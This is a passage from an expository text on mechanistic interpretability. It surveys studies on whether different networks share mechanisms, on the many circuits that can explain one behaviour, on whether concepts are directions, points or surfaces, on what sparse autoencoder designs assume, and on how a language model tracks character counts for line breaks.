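Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on how much detail we include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes Clock and Pizza networks as using one method despite low-level differences. Each group of units narrows the answer down to candidates at regular intervals. For example, in a Pizza network's group with k = 15, a unit that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for numbers 4 higher or lower, since 59/15 is about 3.9. Combining groups with different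 intervals rules out all but one candidate. The method approximates the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. This description explains why several groups are necessary, but predicting which pairs fail when only one circle is left requires the formula with a − b.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Researchers compared two or three candidate mechanisms for the modular addition networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead tried to list every explanation that passes common tests. They used a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough to search exhaustively.

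They first searched for circuits that give all the right answers on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for ways to place the intermediate results in the network's units. They found 159 placements, at least one for each algorithm, that perfectly predicted what happens when an activation from one input replaces the activation from another.

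When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings per network grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

XOR has only four cases, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail when tested on those alone. Inputs between or beyond the four cases would rule out some of the readings, just as (0, 0) separates the sum rule from the difference rule. But the problem isn't limited to XOR. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

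In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found several explanations for how GPT-2 does one task. The task is to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They searched for small sets of connections that can do the task alone, with all other connections set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing connections that earlier searches had found. Two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two sets combined.

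These results are more consistent with a common core than that percentage suggests. Each set contains less than 4% of the model's connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections. Across 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every set, where chance would give practically none. Those 11 alone reached more than 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely reduced its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

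Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. When they excluded all three and split the task into its two sentence patterns, they still found small sets of connections that worked well for each pattern. On the whole task, however, sets without the three averaged only 52.3%, close to guessing between two names. This suggests that the long lists of connections are largely interchangeable, while a short route through the model recurs, although other routes can handle parts of the task.

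The number of acceptable explanations also depends on what they have to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits to produce only the right name, then required them to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter requirement raised the smallest overlap between any two of the resulting circuits from 6.4% to 34%, so the circuits varied less even without new inputs.

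### Does similar geometry go with similar performance?

If so many internal arrangements support the same behaviour, networks with similar arrangements may not have similar abilities. Shkolnikov (2026) tested this with vision models and photographs of hands, using a linear formula to estimate from a model's activations how far each finger was bent. The accuracy of the estimates served as the measure of ability. For each of the 28 pairs of eight models, Shkolnikov compared the difference in accuracy with CKA, a common measure of similarity between two sets of activations, and found no detectable relationship (rank correlation 0.03, p = 0.88). The most similar pair, with a CKA of 0.88, differed more in accuracy than the least similar pair, which had a CKA of 0.41 and almost the same accuracy.

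The geometry of the two measures explains part of this. CKA ignores rotations but changes when one axis stretches, whereas a linear formula can compensate for the stretching with different weights. Shkolnikov also points out that the formula needs only five numbers, one per finger, from about 1,000 coordinates, so very different arrangements can all contain them. The eight models also had similar accuracies, explaining between 48% and 56% of the variance, which makes any relationship hard to see. The result is a good reason not to infer equal ability from a high CKA, but it doesn't show that geometry is irrelevant to how any of the eight models works.

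Sun and Toneva (2026) use similarity more carefully in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They create variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then test whether two models differ more from each other than from their own variants. They also compare activations by how well a linear formula converts one set into the other, so rescaling the units doesn't affect the comparison.

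They checked the method on networks that use known algorithms to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the algorithms sort the list and others count duplicates. On a scale where 1 means that two models are indistinguishable by this method, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. For the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 and Pythia language models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. However, using the method requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter for the task, and Chen and colleagues' results show that different searches can identify different parts.

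### When does geometry explain something?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique, if it predicts what a network will do or lets someone control the network. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a moving body with different quantities but make the same predictions.

This reply works as long as the rival explanations agree on the question at hand. The sum rule and the difference rule are equally good for someone who only needs the four XOR cases, but predicting the answer at (3, 1) requires knowing which one the network follows. Either of Chen and colleagues' two large sets can do the task alone, and removing either one leaves the model with an accuracy of about 46%, so an engineer who wants to disable the ability could remove either. But most of the connections in one set are missing from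 the other, so the choice matters when asking whether the ability uses a particular connection. The remedy is to look for a rival explanation that fits the same evidence and check whether it would lead to a different decision.

A geometric description that fits only the activations used to draw it just redescribes them. For example, seeing separate clusters in a plot of activations coloured by class adds little to knowing that the network can tell the classes apart. A description begins to explain when it predicts something not already in the known outputs. In the examples here, the strips predict the answers to new inputs, the coinciding mirror points predict that the skull stays symmetric after a change of weights, and the midpoints predict which sums a network gets wrong.

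Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend also predicting what an intervention should leave unaffected, because many accounts can predict that damage will do harm. The formula makes both kinds of prediction for the Pizza network with one circle. Scores should almost vanish when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on that circle, and keep their full strength when a and b are equal.

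## Are concepts in large models directions, points or surfaces?

Researchers who studied modular addition knew that the numbers form a cycle, so a circle was an obvious arrangement to look for. For most concepts in a large language or vision model, researchers have no such guide, so they start by assuming what shape concepts take in activation space. The four common assumptions are that concepts are directions, points, surfaces or regions.

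Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the dates of the year lie on a circle, with the middle of spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The four accounts predict different results if we move an activation from (1, 0) to (2, 0).

| Account | What a concept is | What the move does |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | a direction, with strength as length | makes "spring" twice as strong |
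| Points | a landmark that inputs lie near or between | makes the match with spring worse |
| Surfaces | a position on a curve or curved sheet | leaves the curve, so the result represents no date |
| Regions | a cell, or a group of cells | changes the output at a constant rate until it crosses a border |

The three views also differ about (0, 0), which is halfway between spring and autumn and also halfway between summer and winter. If seasons are directions, no season is present there. If they are points, it is an equal mixture of opposite seasons. If dates lie on a curve, it is off the curve and represents no date.

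*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the accounts of concepts as directions and as points. ("Manifold" is the usual technical word for a surface of the kind in the third account.) Both definitions rebuild an activation as z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, where the D's are dictionary entries and no coefficient z is negative. If concepts are directions, every entry has length 1 and the coefficients can be any size. If concepts are points, the entries can lie anywhere but the coefficients must add up to 1. With the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first definition can produce any point in a quarter of the plane, while the second can produce only points on the line segment between the two entries.

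More than one account can fit the same layer. For example, the circle of dates lies in a plane spanned by two directions, but we can also place landmarks along it and divide it into arcs with borders.

### Does the architecture of transformers favour directions?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers have to represent many features linearly. A transformer's final layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix to get a score for each token, and attention heads also pass information on through matrices. Suppose one of these steps obtains a feature, such as "this text is about France", by computing w·h for a fixed vector w. Then only the part of h along w affects the result, and that direction is the same in every text.

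The proof assumes that the feature can be obtained linearly. It identifies which part of h affects the result, but not how the activations are arranged. In the example with dates, the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for spring, 0 for summer and winter, and −1 for autumn. Four such dot products, one per season, are enough to identify the right season for every date on the circle. A linear final layer can therefore work with activations that lie on a curve.

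Saurez and colleagues tested their argument on a small transformer that learned modular division with the numbers up to 96. They replaced its linear final layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. The linear classifier did succeed in some other runs, which were exactly the ones where the vectors for the numbers formed circles. This is good evidence that a nonlinear final layer allows arrangements that a linear layer could not read the answer from. But because the linear classifier worked with circles, the experiment supports linear readouts more than it supports the idea that concepts are single directions.

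A second experiment used the name of a thing, such as the token "France", to find its direction. In 86.0% to 97.6% of the attention heads in a Llama model, depending on which of four data sets was used, such tokens had a higher average cosine with indirect descriptions of the same thing ("the country of the Eiffel Tower") than with descriptions of other things. This result is expected if concepts are directions, but also if they are landmarks, because two activations near the same landmark usually have a high cosine.

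### Cells with their own linear map

The regions account builds on the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with a separate formula y = Ax + c for each region, or cell, of the input space. For example, the previous section's network for the sum rule computes 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The line x₁ + x₂ = 0 divides its inputs into two cells. The formula is 1 − x₁ − x₂ where x₁ + x₂ is positive and 1 + x₁ + x₂ where it is negative.

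Each cell is a polytope, a flat-sided shape that may extend infinitely in some directions. Work on the "polytope lens" treats these cells as the basic units of description. The spline account describes the same structure as one function made of linear pieces that join at the borders.

Within a cell, this account predicts the effect of any step exactly, but there can be a great many cells. A layer of 20 ReLU units with at least 20 inputs can have 2²⁰, or about a million. Bhalla and colleagues cite studies in which trained networks had far fewer cells than the maximum, and others that listed cells to extract exact rules from a network. But we can't tell from a list of cells which ones belong to the same concept. Networks with smooth activation functions, which include many language models, have no exact cells.

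### The shape that each sparse autoencoder assumes

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes one of these accounts, perhaps without noticing. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder, which calculates the coefficients, limits the shape of the region in which a dictionary entry can be active. An entry can match a concept exactly only if the concept's activations fit that shape.

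In the standard type, each entry is a ReLU unit, which is active only on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, which passes a total on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. In the kitchen example from the first section, the mugs are taller than the espresso cups and shorter than the bucket, so a ReLU unit that takes only height as its input can't be active for the mugs without also being active for the cups or the bucket. A third type, TopK, keeps the k highest totals and sets the others to zero. The entries therefore compete, which suits concepts that differ in angle, but TopK uses the same number of entries for every input, however complicated the concept.

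Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to avoid both limits. It stores a prototype pᵢ for each entry and calculates

z = sparsemax(−λd), with dᵢ = ||x − pᵢ||²,

where λ sets how sharply the entries compete. Sparsemax subtracts the same number τ from every value and replaces negative results with zero:

zᵢ = max(0, −λdᵢ − τ).

The encoder sets τ so that the coefficients add up to 1. With λ = 1 and prototypes at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the input 0.25 has squared distances of 0.0625, 0.5625 and 3.0625. The coefficients are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the encoder represents the input as a mixture of the two nearest prototypes. During training, an additional penalty pulls the active prototypes for each input towards that input.

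SpaDE also divides the input space into cells, within which the same entries stay active. Hindupur and colleagues also show that each coefficient is a linear function of x within a cell, because the squared length of x cancels as it does in a nearest-prototype layer.

This formula only partly matches the prototype reading, because only a prototype surrounded by others has a peak from which its activation falls in every direction. The entry at 1 has such a peak, since its coefficient falls from 1 at its prototype to 0 at the neighbouring ones. The entry at 2 has a coefficient of 1 for the input 2 and also for the input 100, because no other prototype is closer. In high dimensions, surrounding a prototype needs many others. With 200 prototypes in a space of 768 dimensions, for example, each one normally has an unlimited region in which its coefficient is 1.

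### Where the assumptions succeed and fail

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the encoders on clusters of points in a plane, treating each cluster as a concept. They scored the best individual entries by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with false positives and false negatives. An entry that is active for all 100 inputs in a cluster and for 200 others scores 0.5. ReLU and JumpReLU entries reached 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 for one that no straight line could. SpaDE reached 1 for both clusters, and TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

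The next test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. The ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE types adapted well, using more entries for clusters that varied in more dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied.

They then turned to trained networks. In a two-layer transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, the parts of speech formed clusters, and SpaDE's best entries identified them perfectly. They also trained each type, with 200 entries, on the activations that photographs from ten classes produced in DINOv2, a vision model. SpaDE's best entries again had the highest F1 scores, reaching 1 for a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps. Some entries also responded to parts of objects, such as fins or dogs' snouts.

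These experiments support the claim that an encoder's shape affects which concepts a single entry can isolate. They don't show that other encoder types lose the concept, because two ReLU entries together can mark off a region that neither can alone. The DINOv2 results are fits to activations, and no intervention tested whether the model uses nearness to the prototypes. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts, such as classes of photograph, which suit an encoder whose coefficients must sum to 1.

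### Landmarks when several concepts combine

Most activations in a language model combine several concepts. Bhalla and colleagues show why this is a problem for landmarks. Suppose an activation is the sum of one part for the day of the week and another, at right angles to it, for a colour. A landmark near real activations must represent a particular combination, such as "Tuesday and green". With 12 colours, covering every combination takes 84 landmarks, whereas separate lists of days and colours would need only 19 entries. If the colour part always has a length of at least 3, every such landmark is about 3 or more away from the curve of days alone. Directions avoid this problem because we can add up only the entries that concern days.

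Their experiments on a Llama model fit this argument. SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in the activations, while most of the direction-based types explained around 85% or more. An autoencoder can separate a few classes well and still miss much of what the activations contain, so this result is consistent with SpaDE's high F1 scores on photographs.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible way to combine points, in which an activation in DINOv2 is a sum of several mixtures, such as a mixture of animals plus a mixture of colours plus a mixture of textures. The points in each mixture are called archetypes. With ten archetypes of each kind, 30 points can cover 1,000 combinations of animal, colour and texture. Attention is a plausible mechanism, because the weights in each attention head are never negative and add up to 1, so each head produces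 a mixture, and the model then adds up the results from all heads. The case for archetypes rests on this mechanism and on how well they fit the activations, rather than on experiments that move an activation from one archetype to another.

The board game Othello is an extreme case of combination, since each of its 64 squares is empty or holds a disc of one of two colours. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types of sparse autoencoder on its activations, including SpaDE and a version that uses cosines instead of distances. They measured the distance between activations at consecutive moves. This distance tended to be shorter than usual at illegal moves, so they used it to detect them. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this method picked out the illegal one about 68% of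 the time with the original activations and about 75% of the time with the coefficients of the best autoencoder.

The best type was Gated, which is based on directions and decides separately whether an entry is active and how strongly. The comparison is informative because all eight types used similar numbers of active entries, between 184 and 260. But they differed widely in how well their entries could reconstruct the board. Detecting illegal moves from the length of a step is also an indirect test of whether squares or positions are points. The detector is purely correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave interventions to later work.

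### Do direction-based dictionaries capture curves?

Direction-based autoencoders can represent a curve even though each entry is straight, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways they can do so. An autoencoder **captures** a surface if a small, fixed group of entries reconstructs all of it, using no more entries than the number of dimensions needed to contain the surface. Otherwise, different entries cover different parts, which they call **tiling**. In one form, shattering, neighbouring parts use almost entirely separate entries. In another, dilution, many entries overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole surface.

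They tested five direction-based types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences in which one quantity varied. The average activations lay near simple shapes, such as a line for temperature, a circle for days of the week and a helix for years. None of the five types captured these shapes compactly. Adding entries kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions that contained the shape, as dilution predicts. A small share of the extra entries may be unavoidable. Because coefficients can't be negative, two directions reach less than half of a plane, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three.

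Individual entries were active over limited, overlapping parts of a surface. Among the entries for calendar years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Autoencoders trained in different ways divided the same surface differently, and the directions of their entries matched only weakly. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared all the coefficients for inputs on a given surface, the arrangement of those inputs was very similar across autoencoders.

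To test whether the model uses these shapes, they moved an activation through the averages for successive values of a quantity. For temperature, the model's next word changed smoothly from "freezing" to "burning". This shows that the position affects behaviour, but temperature lies on a line, so a direction explains the result just as well. The circle of days would allow a sharper test. Moving straight from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle, while moving along it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model uses the curve, the two paths should produce different answers.

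### How a language model counts characters

The most detailed evidence for a curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits.

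Among 10 million dictionary entries, the researchers found ten that rose and fell smoothly with the number of characters in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They then calculated the average activation for every count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A linear formula could still predict the count very accurately (R² of 0.985), just as we can work out how far up a spiral staircase a step is from its height alone.

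Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses these six dimensions. First, they removed the dimensions, which raised the model's prediction error a lot when the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. Second, in a sentence whose last line was 42 characters long, they replaced the average for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break or the next word, "aluminum", even when they replaced only the part in the six dimensions.

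These interventions show that the position in the six dimensions affects behaviour. On their own, they don't show that the curve matters, since 150 separate landmarks would pass the same tests. The evidence about shape comes from how attention heads compare the count with the line width. Suppose a count of i lies at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k lies at 2k degrees. If a head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, the dot product of the two vectors is

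cos(2(k − i) − 10), with the angle in degrees.

The dot product is highest when k − i = 5, so the head responds most when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the count i and the width k each lay on a straight line, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with either number and so has no peak at a fixed difference.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar. Before the rotation, the vectors for counts and widths were only weakly aligned, with cosines of at most about 0.25. After it, the cosine was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. The response of a single head of this kind doesn't show whether the number of remaining characters is above or below the head's peak. If the peak is at 11, for instance, 5 and 17 give the same response. Gurnee and colleagues found one head whose output did not separate 5 from 17, and others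 with different peaks, so the combined output did separate them. After finding the first head, they correctly predicted that there would be more.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random case that needed a line break above a random case that didn't 91% of the time.

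They also used this account to mislead the model. The heads that locate the previous line break sometimes attend to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. This is a good test of the mechanism that finds the start of the line, but it gives less evidence about the curve.

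The interventions therefore test the causal role of the count's geometry, and the rotation in the attention heads gives a specific reason for the curve. The interventions do not show how the model would respond to a position off the curve, between two distant counts.

### Training the shape without training the answers

If a curve causes good behaviour, making it more regular should improve that behaviour. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by training its internal activations towards an ideal shape, without rewarding correct answers. On the line-breaking task, this reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the answers reduced it to 4.6.

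The other task asked questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with up to 95 months to add. Earlier work had found that the model adds 6 and 4 as ordinary numbers, using circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, even though months repeat every 12. The original model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. Training the circles raised this to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from training on the answers.

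However, the more regular circles did not explain the improvement on their own. When Todd and colleagues copied only those coordinates from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. So the shape is a useful training target, but training towards it also changed other parts of the activations, and the improvement depended on those changes.

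### Reading an entry that covers part of a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the counting entries from examples that activated them. Dozens of entries seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but the examples didn't show how the entries differed. The texts differed in topic and wording, and they shared a character count that nobody would notice while reading. The differences between entries became clear only when the researchers ran the entries on text with known line widths.

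An entry's top examples can share an obvious theme and still suggest the wrong shape. On the circle of dates, the entry ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) is tuned along a direction, since its activation rises from 0.5 at (1, 0) to 1.5 at (2, 0). Its top examples all come from the middle of spring, as a prototype's would, but its activation peaks there only because the data stay on the circle.

This causes a problem when we use the entry to change the model's behaviour. If we start at summer, (0, 1), and want to reach spring, (1, 0), adding (1, 0) takes us to (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and points halfway between the two seasons. To reach spring, we would also have to remove the summer part. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason changing a single entry often works badly.

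For a quantity that varies gradually, it is therefore better to construct inputs that differ only in that quantity and plot the activations of many entries together. An entry that responds to the last digit of a year might have 1953, 1983 and 2013 as its top examples, and someone could easily invent a historical theme for them. A plot over all the years would show the ten-year pattern and which other entries are needed to identify the decade.
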